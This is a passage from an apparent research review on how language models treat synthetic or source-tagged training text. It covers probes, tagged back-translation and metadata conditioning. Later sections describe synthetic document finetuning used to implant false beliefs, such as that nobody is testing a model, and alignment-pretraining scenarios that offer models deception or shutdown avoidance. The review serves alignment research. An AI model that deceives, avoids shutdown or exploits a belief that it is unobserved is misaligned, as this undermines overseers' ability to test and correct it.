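The probes could not recover a definition's tag, but a later experiment found that activations do contain information about when the model learned about an alias. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on six similar datasets, one after another. Each contained questions and answers about different people, again under random aliases. The researchers then asked the model a new question about each alias and averaged the activations for each dataset. The six averages fell in training order along one direction in activation space.

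Linear probes could tell aliases in the first dataset from those in the last more than 90% of the time, including aliases the probes weren't trained on. The researchers also finetuned a model that had been trained on two datasets to identify which dataset an alias came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time on new aliases. A model can therefore learn to output this information, but the experiment doesn't show that models normally use it.

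"Recency" only approximately describes what the direction encodes. When the researchers trained again on an earlier dataset, its average moved to the most recent end, so the direction does not record when the model first saw a dataset. But training on one dataset for 15 passes instead of five also moved its average further toward the recent end. After 30 more passes over all six datasets mixed together, when the model had seen them all equally recently, a probe could still tell the first dataset from the last about 63% of the time. The direction may partly reflect how strongly the model has learned about an alias.

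The researchers tried to explain the signal away by matching the datasets on simpler properties:

- **Activation statistics:** They matched six properties, including the length of the activation vector and its largest value. At most token positions, probes trained on the matched data did about as well as probes trained on random samples of the same size.
- **Confidence:** They matched seven properties of the model's next-token scores, including entropy, with similar results.
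- **Longer outputs:** They matched the uncertainty and variety of 20 sampled continuations. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions but left most of the signal.

In control tests, probe accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers mixed all the data from the start, used a model that hadn't been finetuned, or shuffled the labels. Because of the matching, simple confidence probably doesn't explain the result, but a subtler form of familiarity still could.

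Developers often add synthetic documents at the end of training. If a probe can distinguish facts learned from those documents from facts learned earlier, it may be detecting the order of training rather than the origin of the documents. An experimenter could control for this by shuffling human-written and synthetic documents into the same training batches.

### Larger models and natural cues

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a related test in which the largest model was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The researchers finetuned it on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained an unsourced description that agreed with one of the two. For the other 20, the researchers tested whether the model would recall TechNews's version.

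It did so 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all 40 chatbots, 100% when it had been right about 90% of them, 92% when it had been right about 75%, and 60% when the two sources were equally reliable. The effect is large, but it may not reflect a change in learning. All the training took place in one stage, and the test measured only which description the model recalled, so GPT-3 could have learned both versions and chosen between them when asked.

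Real documents rarely begin with the name of their source, so a model would usually have to judge the source from cues such as style. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao et al., 2024) tested this by finetuning Llama-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person had two sets of biographies, which were written in different styles and gave conflicting facts. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the first style's version of a fact. A score of 50% means no preference.

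| Styles compared | Plain test sentences | Novel-style test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7 | 63.1 |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3 | 50.8 |
| Social media over novel | 50.2 | 49.3 |

The preference for formal text persisted even when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so a match between training and test styles can't explain it. Results for individual facts were less stable, so the exact wording evidently matters as well as the style. When the test sentences changed, the preference for a newspaper's version over a novel's fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates but rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for degree subjects.

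Li and colleagues propose that models favour styles whose facts tend to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported one style's version of the facts about some people, then measured which style the model preferred for other people. When the biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, the model no longer preferred newspapers. When nine biographies supported novels for every one that supported newspapers, the model preferred novels. The researchers used the same method to create preferences between invented newspapers, and even between volumes of one publication numbered below and above 1,000.

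In all these experiments, a "reliable" source is one that agrees with other training data, whether or not its claims are true. A widespread falsehood could therefore make the sources that repeat it seem reliable. For the same reason, there is little reason to expect models to learn less from machine-generated text. Such text is usually formal and correctly spelled, and it will often agree with the rest of the training data if much of that data comes from similar models. One experiment directly tested whether models discount documents they can recognize as synthetic and found no effect.

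Neither Krasheninnikov and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested their explanations by pretraining a large model on real documents. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported a related benefit from explicit source tags in 2024, but their useful documents were those about frequently mentioned subjects, not those that agreed with other data. Researchers still don't know how much implicit meta-learning happens in ordinary pretraining. Web text contains far more examples of each source than these experiments used, but it also contains many more cues to sort through, and the links between source and accuracy are much weaker.

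### Trust in sources named in a prompt

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models clearly preferred some sources named in a prompt over others. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact about a fictional person, place or product, and measured how much attributing the tables to invented sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

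Repetition could reverse this order. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over a government agency's table, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Two separate copies from different users produced a shift of about 34 points, but one table attributed to both users produced a shift of only about 6. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources that agreed. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original order.

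Models' preferences among real sources also depend on the subject. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) attached different journal names to equivalent research papers and asked models to choose between them. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Taking a journal's expertise into account this way seems reasonable, but telling the models to disregard the source had little effect.

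Models are worse at using an explicit statement of reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions after reading a predictor's answer and its stated accuracy. With four options, and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives

change in log odds of the predicted answer = log [3r / (1 − r)]

where r is the predictor's accuracy. At 25%, the prediction carries no information and the change should be zero. At 5%, the odds of the predicted answer should fall by a factor of about 6, and at 1% by a factor of 33. Yet both models moved towards the predicted answer even when its stated accuracy was 25% or 0%, and they moved further towards it at 1% than at 5%.

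None of these prompt experiments measures a change in how much a model learns from each source. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues placed each definition in the same prompt as its question, the model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others, even with new aliases. But it had only learned how to use definitions within a prompt, and the researchers found no implicit meta-learning. Similarly, a model that favours a government table in a prompt might learn equally from both tables if it trained on them. Schuster and colleagues finetuned one model, Gemma-3-4B, to make its answers less sensitive to repetition, not to find out which source's facts it would learn.

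## What happens when training text is labelled with its source?

Developers can put a source tag, a token or short string, at the start of each training document so that the model doesn't have to infer where the document came from. Researchers have used tags to mark machine translations and to give a document's web address or quality rating. Tags have often improved the trained model, but they can make it worse at handling untagged text.

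### What a tag changes

Without a tag, the best prediction of the next token is a weighted sum over the possible sources. With a tag, the model no longer has to estimate the source, and only one term of the sum remains:

P(next token | source, text so far)

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to explain why tags give developers more control. When a model is trained without tags, whoever writes the prompt also shapes the model's estimate of the source, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can lead it to write like a Reddit user.

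Suppose human writers choose "utilize" over "use" 5% of the time and machines 45% of the time. On an even mixture of untagged documents, a model that can't yet tell whether a human or a machine is writing should give "utilize" a probability of 25%. If every machine-generated document starts with a tag, the model can learn 45% for tagged text and 5% for the rest. Facts that both kinds of document state in the same way don't depend on the tag, so the model can learn them from both. A user who leaves out the tag should then get human word choice and the facts from both sources.

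This outcome isn't guaranteed, because the model could also tie the facts to the tag and fail to recall them without it. Without a tag, an ideal predictor has to infer which of two equally common sources wrote a document, but this adds at most 0.69 nats to its total loss on the document. If a two-way tag helps a lot, either the model is bad at inferring the source or the tag changes what it learns from the text.

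### Tagged back-translation

Machine translation provides the clearest early example of marking synthetic text. Developers of an English-to-German system usually have far more German text than translated pairs. They therefore use a second model to translate human-written German sentences into English, and also train on the resulting pairs, with the machine-generated English as input and the original German as output. This method, called back-translation, goes only one way, unlike the round trip that Cegin and colleagues used.

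In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) put a reserved token before each machine-generated input, left the human-translated pairs unmarked, and tested the system on inputs without the token. The table gives average BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a system's output matches human translations.

| Training data | English–German | English–Romanian | English–French |
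|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| With back-translations | 33.1 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| With noised back-translations | 34.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.8 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

For French, untagged back-translations lowered the score by 3.6 points, and tagged ones raised it by 1.3. Caswell and colleagues ran each French experiment only once and suspected a flaw in their set-up, because their scores were lower than in earlier work.

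Models can separate synthetic from human text without an explicit tag. Caswell and colleagues found that deleting, blanking and shuffling words in the machine-made inputs improved back-translation mainly because the noise acted as a hidden tag. Earlier researchers had also found that noise helped, but thought it did so by making the inputs more varied. When Caswell and colleagues trained only on back-translations, with no human pairs to tell them apart from, noise lowered the German score by 0.9 points. When they noised the human pairs too, so that noise no longer distinguished the two kinds, adding a tag raised the score by 1.5 points. Combining noise with a tag was no better than using either alone.

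The models could therefore use an obvious sign of machine origin, but the subtler signs in ordinary machine translations were evidently not enough, since adding tags still made a difference.

Caswell and colleagues also put the tag on ordinary test sentences, which lowered BLEU by 2.9 points on average. The share of output words that also appeared in the input rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% in the back-translated data. This suggests that the model had learned to associate the tag with habits of machine translation, such as copying words.

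### Why untagged models did worse

Many translation test sets mix sentences originally written in the source language with sentences produced by human translators. Human translations, like machine translations, tend to be simpler and more standardised. *Tagged Back-translation Revisited* (Marie, Rubino and Fujita, 2020) reports separate scores for the two kinds of sentence. The table gives the change in BLEU on the 2014 test sets from adding 25 million back-translations.

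| Direction | Original text, untagged | Original text, tagged | Translated text, untagged | Translated text, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −2.5 | −0.3 | +7.0 | +4.0 |
| English to German | −3.3 | +0.2 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
| French to English | −4.7 | 0.0 | +5.6 | +2.5 |
| English to French | −12.1 | +1.5 | +6.1 | +3.0 |

The 12.1-point loss was the largest, but untagged back-translations lowered scores for original text in every year and direction. The untagged models applied what they had learned from machine-made inputs to human writing, and tags almost entirely prevented this. Tags mattered much less with only 200,000 human-translated pairs, when back-translation improved scores for both kinds of text even without a tag.

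Other results suggest that the tag marks translated text in general, not just machine output. When Marie and colleagues tagged test sentences written by human translators, scores rose in six of eight tests. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) treats the tag as a rough way to identify pairs whose output side is original writing. Using a classifier to tag the human pairs on the same basis added at most 0.2 BLEU.

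Tagging remained in use, but its benefit varied. In *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019), tags raised the score by 1.89 points for English and German but lowered it by 0.23 for English and Vietnamese. *The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) reports a gain of 1.9 points from tags, and *No Language Left Behind* (2022) compares several tagging schemes for a system covering about 200 languages.

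A language model trained on synthetic documents learns to produce machine text, whereas a back-translation system always learns to produce human text. Caswell and colleagues tried the equivalent of the language model's case in translation by training on human inputs paired with machine-made outputs. Tagging these pairs made no substantial difference, and often lowered the score by about 0.2 points. For German, adding the pairs gave worse results than using human translations alone, with or without tags. If the tags had confined the machine's habits to tagged text, adding tagged pairs should not have made translations of untagged text worse.

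### Good and bad tags

Tags can also let a model learn from text that its developers don't want it to imitate. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five training objectives on three problems: toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. Conditional training worked best overall. In this method, an automatic scorer rated each sentence or line, and the researchers put a "good" token before those above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. To generate text, they gave the model the "good" token first.

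Tagging the training text reduced unwanted output while keeping performance on other tasks at the level of ordinary pretraining. Pretraining with feedback also worked much better than pretraining normally and correcting the model afterwards. However, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, reports worse results on one measure of capability, which compares the model's predictions with GPT-3's. The thesis suggests that text without tags had become unfamiliar to the model.

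Castillo and colleagues have since replaced the two tags with 844 labels, each standing for a group of sparse-autoencoder features. The labels describe the content of each short segment of text, not its origin. A separate part of the network processes them, so the prompt cannot overwrite them. The resulting model, with about three billion parameters, was easier to steer than comparable open models and resisted prompts designed to counteract the steering. To make the model rely on the labels, the researchers spliced documents together so that earlier text gave less information about what came next. A tag on synthetic text might similarly have little influence if the text's style already reveals its origin.

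### Useful facts and junk

A tag can also affect how many facts a model stores. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on invented biographies, with details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. They used the models' predictions to estimate how many bits of this information each model had stored. Models trained only on these biographies, with 100 exposures to each fact, stored about one bit per parameter.

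The researchers then filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the amount of useful information the model stored fell by a factor of up to 20. Putting a special token before every useful biography as a tag reduced the loss to a factor of 2. For a model with 100 million parameters, this means about 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the tag. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, the tagged model stored as much as it would have without junk, while the untagged one stored only a third as much.

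When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the models stored as many useful facts as they did without it. The damage therefore seems to come from new facts that never recur.

This experiment probably overstates how much a tag would help with synthetic text. The useful and junk biographies used the same sentence templates and differed only in the names, so they were hard to tell apart without the tag. Synthetic text usually differs from human text in style. Much of it also rephrases existing documents, which may make it more like the repetitive junk that did no harm in the experiment.

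### Web addresses in pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed putting a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, before every web page so that a model could identify on its own which sites are worth learning from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this on real web text. They included the domain name for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They calculated the loss only on the page's text, so the model learned to use the domain name without learning to produce it.

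After 160 billion tokens, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with domain names averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the domain names saved a third of the data. The saving sounds more impressive than the one-point gain because, at this stage, 50% more data adds only one point. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, but they also found gains in models from 600 million to eight billion parameters and on three web collections. Domain names did not improve the model's average next-token prediction.

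The final untagged phase was essential. A model trained with domain names throughout averaged 50.3 when tested without them, more than five points below the ordinary model. Some of its abilities evidently depended on the tag. A developer who tagged synthetic documents would run the same risk if the model were never trained on similar material without the tag.

Users can also choose a tag when they run the model. Gao and colleagues tested their model on common sense with no worked examples. It scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

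Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the model didn't need to recognise the names. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may learn which sources are useful and prioritise them, much as in implicit meta-learning, or grouping documents may help it organise what it learns without ranking the sources. The random-string result fits both explanations, because a model could still learn which strings tend to precede useful text. Short topic descriptions, such as "gaming forum", worked almost as well as domain names, which fits the second explanation better because a topic does not identify a particular source.

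### Which tags save data?

Later experiments confirmed that tagging documents with their web addresses can reduce the amount of training data a model needs. However, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found no average gain from Gao and colleagues' two-phase method, although the study used different data and tests. Mixing in 10% untagged documents throughout training worked better. With full web addresses on the other 90%, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But the gain appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the tagged model scored 46.9 and the ordinary one 46.7.

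*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of tag using the same type of model. The table gives average scores on nine tests after 100 billion tokens, and the number of tokens each tagged model needed to match ordinary training.

| Tag before each document | Possible values | Average score | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 | 100 billion |
| Web address | Very many | 47.7 | 60 billion |
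| Detailed quality score | About 30 | 47.3 | 60 billion |
| Rounded quality score | 3 | 46.6 | No saving |
| Topic and format, in free wording | Unlimited | 47.3 | 80 billion |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7 | No saving |

Fan and colleagues conclude that a tag has to be fine-grained to help. That holds within each kind of tag, but the number of possible values can't fully explain the results, since about 30 quality scores helped and 576 combinations of topic and format did not. The differences are also small. Putting the same five new, meaningless tokens before every document raised the average to 47.1. Web addresses and detailed quality scores each helped on their own. Using them together sped up early training, but the final result was about the same as with ordinary training.

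The position of a tag can matter as much as its content. A rounded quality score had no effect at the start of a document, but at the end it reduced the tokens needed to 80 billion. When the score came at the end, the researchers trained the model to predict it, so the model had to infer the document's quality from the text instead of reading it from a tag at the start.

### When tags make a model worse

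Supplying the source during training can weaken a model's ability to infer it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this on artificial sequences of symbols generated by 32 grammars, or sets of rules. Five two-way choices of rules determined each grammar. In training, half of the sequences began with tags giving some or all of these choices, and the other half began with blank tokens. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of an untagged sequence and measured how often they completed it correctly.

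| Choices given by the tags | After 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 |
| Three of five | 7 | 88 | 88 |
| All five | 0 | 74 | 83 |

The tagged models failed when the prompt was too short for them to identify the grammar, but caught up or did slightly better once it was longer. This could explain why training with web addresses helped Fan and colleagues' models only when the test questions came with worked examples, which make the prompt much longer. The average loss on untagged sequences was about the same for all the models, probably because uncertainty about the grammar affects only the first few tokens of a long sequence.

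Higuchi and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the grammar from the models' activations. After five tokens, the probes did much better than chance on the model trained without tags, but no better than chance on models trained with three or five tags. This difference largely disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens. Tagging synthetic text could therefore make its origin harder to identify from the activations when the tag is absent, at least early in a document.

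Fan and colleagues seem to show the opposite in *Beyond URLs*, where tagged models represented a document's topic slightly better than ordinary ones. But they took the activations from up to 100 tokens into each document, where Higuchi and colleagues also found little disadvantage. Fan and colleagues also used small neural networks as probes, which can extract information that a linear probe would miss.

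### Tagging synthetic text in pretraining

No pretraining experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to tag synthetic text as synthetic and measure the effect. Researchers usually just mix synthetic text with human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports results from about 600 models trained on natural text, synthetic text and shuffled mixtures of the two. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a method that draws each training batch from two streams, one of real documents and one that also includes machine-written rephrasings. The method controls the proportions, but its description doesn't mention tagging the rephrasings.

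Developers do use other source tags. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose training documents began with their content type (such as code, books, papers or web pages), language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about where news articles came from, and attributes most of that benefit to the web address.

Results for other tags conflict on whether a "synthetic" tag would help. A single tag greatly improved translation systems when the machine-made text was the input, but not when it was the output. In web pretraining, a quality tag with three possible values didn't reduce the amount of training data needed when placed at the start of a document, but did when placed at the end. A tag that marks text only as human or synthetic has even fewer values. Naming the generating model and the prompt would be more specific,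 but extra detail doesn't always help. Caswell and colleagues gave their back-translations a different tag for each of ten years of news, and the system did no better than with one tag for all of them.

Average test scores could also miss the main benefit of tags, which would be to let a model learn facts from synthetic documents without adopting their style. An experimenter could test for this by training three models on the same mixture of human and synthetic text, one with correct tags, one with the tags shuffled among the documents, and one with no tags. All three would then write without tags and answer questions about facts found only in the synthetic documents. If tags work as intended, the model trained with correct tags should write more like the human documents than the other two models do, and recall just as many of the facts.

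## Does a model discount a document that it can tell is synthetic?

The most direct test so far found little sign that a model learns less from a document's claims when it can tell that the document is synthetic. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model on machine-written documents that presented false claims as true. Before the training, the model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, but afterwards it answered questions as if most of the claims were true.

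Their method, synthetic document finetuning, is common in safety research, where it is used to study how a model behaves when it holds a particular false belief, such as that nobody is testing it. Researchers would prefer that the model not recognize the documents as synthetic, so they have a practical reason to ask whether it discounts them when it does.

### Implanting a false claim

Slocum and colleagues used 24 false claims that varied in plausibility. Some were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were invented news events, dated either before or after the end of the model's training data. In one, the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.

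The documents for each claim were based on a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true. A language model used this description to plan types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then came up with ideas for each type, and then wrote and revised the documents. The researchers finetuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens in total, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They usually implanted one claim in each copy of the model.

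They compared this with two methods that take less compute. The first put the claim in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 prompts written by Claude. The second edited the weights directly with a technique called AlphaEdit, which worked badly throughout.

### Did the model believe it?

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so the researchers looked for three signs of one. The first was whether the model used the claim in other tasks. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. The finetuned models used the implanted claims widely, though less so when the claims were egregious. Models given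 the claims in their prompts also used them widely.

When the researchers challenged the models, the finetuned ones mostly stood by the false claim, while the prompted ones often gave it up. The researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that asserted the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference. A finetuned Qwen model changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning, even when told to look for contradictions.

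Training on egregiously false claims had less robust effects. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

For the last test, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones on general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. They take the probe's errors as a sign of genuine belief. Except for the most egregious claims, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. But it made the same mistake with prompted models, which stopped asserting the claims under pressure, so these errors alone are weak evidence of belief.

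A harder test used Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, with 20 false claims and 20 true ones implanted together. The researchers trained probes on these and on 20 subjects they had not implanted, holding out one subject at a time for testing. The probes now detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed three of the five invented events set before the model's training data ended and all of those set after.

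The implanted true claims were an important control because the model had also learned them from synthetic documents, so a probe that detected only synthetic origin would have classified them as false. When the researchers removed these claims from the probe's training data, the probe identified more of the invented events from before the cutoff as false. The activations therefore probably contain some trace of which facts came from the synthetic documents. That trace could come from the order of training, or from descriptions of claims as surprising, which Slocum and colleagues found to be much more common in the synthetic documents than in web text.

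### The model could tell

To test whether the model could recognise the documents as synthetic, Slocum and colleagues asked it to rate 40 of them on how machine-generated they looked. The original Llama-3.3-70B often rated them nearly as synthetic as documents that began with a statement that they were synthetic. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may not assess a document's realism during training, or that its assessment may have little effect on what it learns.

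We can't tell from the ratings which of these possibilities is right, because the model gave them when asked, not during training. Quaremba and colleagues' probes could detect machine text in the activations of a smaller Llama model without the model being asked, so the information was probably also present during training. But nobody measured it then, or tested whether documents with a stronger signal of machine origin changed the weights less.

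The ratings may also depend on more than a document's origin. After finetuning, the models rated the same documents on their finetuning topic as more realistic than the original model had. For some plausible claims, they rated the documents as more realistic than real web pages. Either finetuning had made the documents' style familiar, or the original model had rated them lower partly because their claims conflicted with what it had learned.

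A larger gap is that the experiment included no human-written documents making the same claims. It therefore shows that a model can learn false claims from text it recognises as synthetic, but not whether it learns them as readily as from human-written text.

### Credibility and realism

Slocum and colleagues tested some related cues by having Claude rewrite the documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to plausible invented ones, and a third removed names and affiliations. Belief in the claims was about the same for all three. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, which fits the preference for formal text that Li and colleagues found in Llama-2. But that rewrite also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

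To test the effect of realism, the researchers started with poor documents that contradicted their own story and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". The trained model's belief in the claim became much stronger when Claude made the documents more consistent and had them support the claim more directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less. The standard revision step strengthened belief even though Claude rated the revised documents as more likely to be synthetic.

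Telling models about the method didn't reduce their belief in the implanted claims either. The researchers trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document finetuning before implanting the claims, and gave another set the post in the prompt afterwards.

### The DOCTAG prefix

In the main experiments, every synthetic document began with the word DOCTAG in angle brackets and the web pages did not, so the tag perfectly identified synthetic documents within this training run. The researchers masked the tag, meaning they left it out of the loss, as Gao and colleagues did with domain names.

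They added the tag because the finetuned models kept bringing up the implanted claims in conversations about loosely related subjects. The mixture formula shows why this would happen. If half of all training documents are about one topic, the best prediction at the start of an unmarked document gives that topic a probability of about one half. If those documents are tagged, the model can give the topic a high probability after the tag and a very low one otherwise.

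The tag worked much as this suggests. In conversations without it, models trained with tags mentioned the claim less often than models trained on the same mixture without tags. They were also almost unable to name the claim when told that they had recently learned something false. Yet they still believed it about as firmly as the models trained without tags. When the researchers trained the model to predict the tag instead of masking it, belief weakened, mainly on two of the tests.

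A developer who tagged synthetic text in pretraining would hope for the same outcome, but Slocum and colleagues showed this only for the model's choice of topic. They didn't test whether the tag also stopped the model from picking up the documents' style.

### Warnings that a document is false

DOCTAG has no meaning in ordinary English, so a model had no reason to distrust what followed it. Slocum and colleagues also tried explicit warnings. A short warning at the top of each document said that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A longer warning also summarised the story and pointed out which parts were untrue. In other experiments, they told the model to pretend that the claims were true.

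| Change to the training text | Plausible claims | Egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| Short warning before each document | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
| Longer warning naming the false parts | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
| Warning inside training conversations | No effect | Weaker belief |
| Instruction to pretend, before each document | Weaker belief on some tests | No belief |
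| Instruction to pretend, before each conversation | No belief | No belief |

When asked directly, the models easily recognised from the warnings that the documents were false. Even a warning that a model can understand may therefore do little to prevent training on the text from changing the model's answers.

The model may have discounted documents with warnings for both plausible and egregious claims, despite the difference in results. Belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the main experiments used 40,000, so a model that gave each document half its usual weight would still have had more than enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documents provide 20 nats of evidence, and that the log odds of a claim start at −5 if it is plausible and −15 if it is egregious. Without a warning, they end at 15 and 5, so the model gives both claims a probability above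 99%. If a warning halves the evidence, they end at 5 and −5, so the probability is still above 99% for the plausible claim but below 1% for the egregious one.

A warning that weakened learning equally for every claim could therefore produce the pattern in the table. Repeating the experiment with about 2,000 documents, when the model is only beginning to believe plausible claims, would be a more sensitive test.

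### Why did pretending work?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend makes training change the part of the model that plays roles rather than its ordinary beliefs. They did not look for such a part in the weights or activations.

In the conversations that blocked belief, the system prompt contained the whole false story. A simpler explanation may be that the model could predict the answers from the prompt, so it stored less of the story in its weights. DOCTAG doesn't contain the claim, so it can't help the model in this way.

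A later experiment supports this explanation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, finetuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims. Each document came after a masked tag that stated its claim, and they did not tell the model to pretend. They used three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest rate, the model believed a claim when the tag stated it, but without the tag it believed the claim no more than it had before finetuning. At the two higher rates, it came to believe the claims without the tag as well.

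Putting a claim in the context can therefore keep a model from absorbing it, but only if the training is gentle enough. This probably doesn't fully explain the pretend result, since the longer warning also summarised the false story but didn't keep the model from absorbing it. That comparison is also imperfect, because one experiment used documents and the other used conversations.

### Learning from documents and from prompts

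Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe anything placed in the tag, so that they wouldn't have to train a new one for every claim. The original Qwen model's answers sometimes relied on a false claim in the tag, but those answers almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. The researchers counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the source.

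By that measure, the original model believed new claims in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 other claims, and to 86% when the number of other claims was 10,000. However, models finetuned on documents about a single claim defended it better when challenged.

The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely in the output. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the original model processed a false claim from the prompt. They appeared far less often in the model trained on tagged documents and in a model that had learned the claim through ordinary synthetic document finetuning. A model finetuned on one claim still treated other false claims as false, so the training had not removed its ability to represent falsehood.

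A model can thus keep track of which claims came from its prompt, and avoid accepting them as true. It seems much less able to do this when it learns the same claims in training. This could be because the prompt is still available to later tokens while the model answers, but a training document is not.

Models also tend to generalise better from information in their context than from finetuning on it, according to *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). Adding worked-out inferences to the finetuning data narrowed the difference. Slocum and colleagues' documents probably worked so well for a similar reason. When they replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of one description, the model still answered direct questions as if the claim were true, but used the claim much less in related tasks.

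### Why didn't the model learn to distrust the documents?

These results seem hard to reconcile with implicit meta-learning, probably because training had taught the models different things about the marks. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags predicted whether a definition would help with other training text, whereas nothing in Slocum and colleagues' experiments taught the model that a warning or an obscure source predicted unhelpful text.

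All the documents on a topic carried the same warning and agreed with one another, so each one helped predict the rest. If anything, training on this data would have favored trusting documents with the warning more.

A model might have learned from pretraining that text labelled false tends to conflict with other text. But there are probably few web pages where a statement that the page is fabricated is followed by 500 words of earnest argument for its claims. Finetuning also seems to handle denials badly in general. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites *Negation Neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, May 2026) as evidence that models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations. A warning is a single negation followed by many sentences that assert the claim, and each of those sentences contributes to the loss.

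The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Models can learn to discount a mark when it has predicted unhelpful text, but they don't discount text just because they could identify it as synthetic or false. An experiment could test this by first training a model on many topics where documents with a certain mark conflict with the rest of the data. It would then give the model synthetic documents on new topics with the same mark, which is the only step Slocum and colleagues took.

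### Could alignment pretraining backfire?

The question is more pressing now that some researchers add synthetic documents to pretraining to shape how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of one model's training data was synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and does what its developers would want. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

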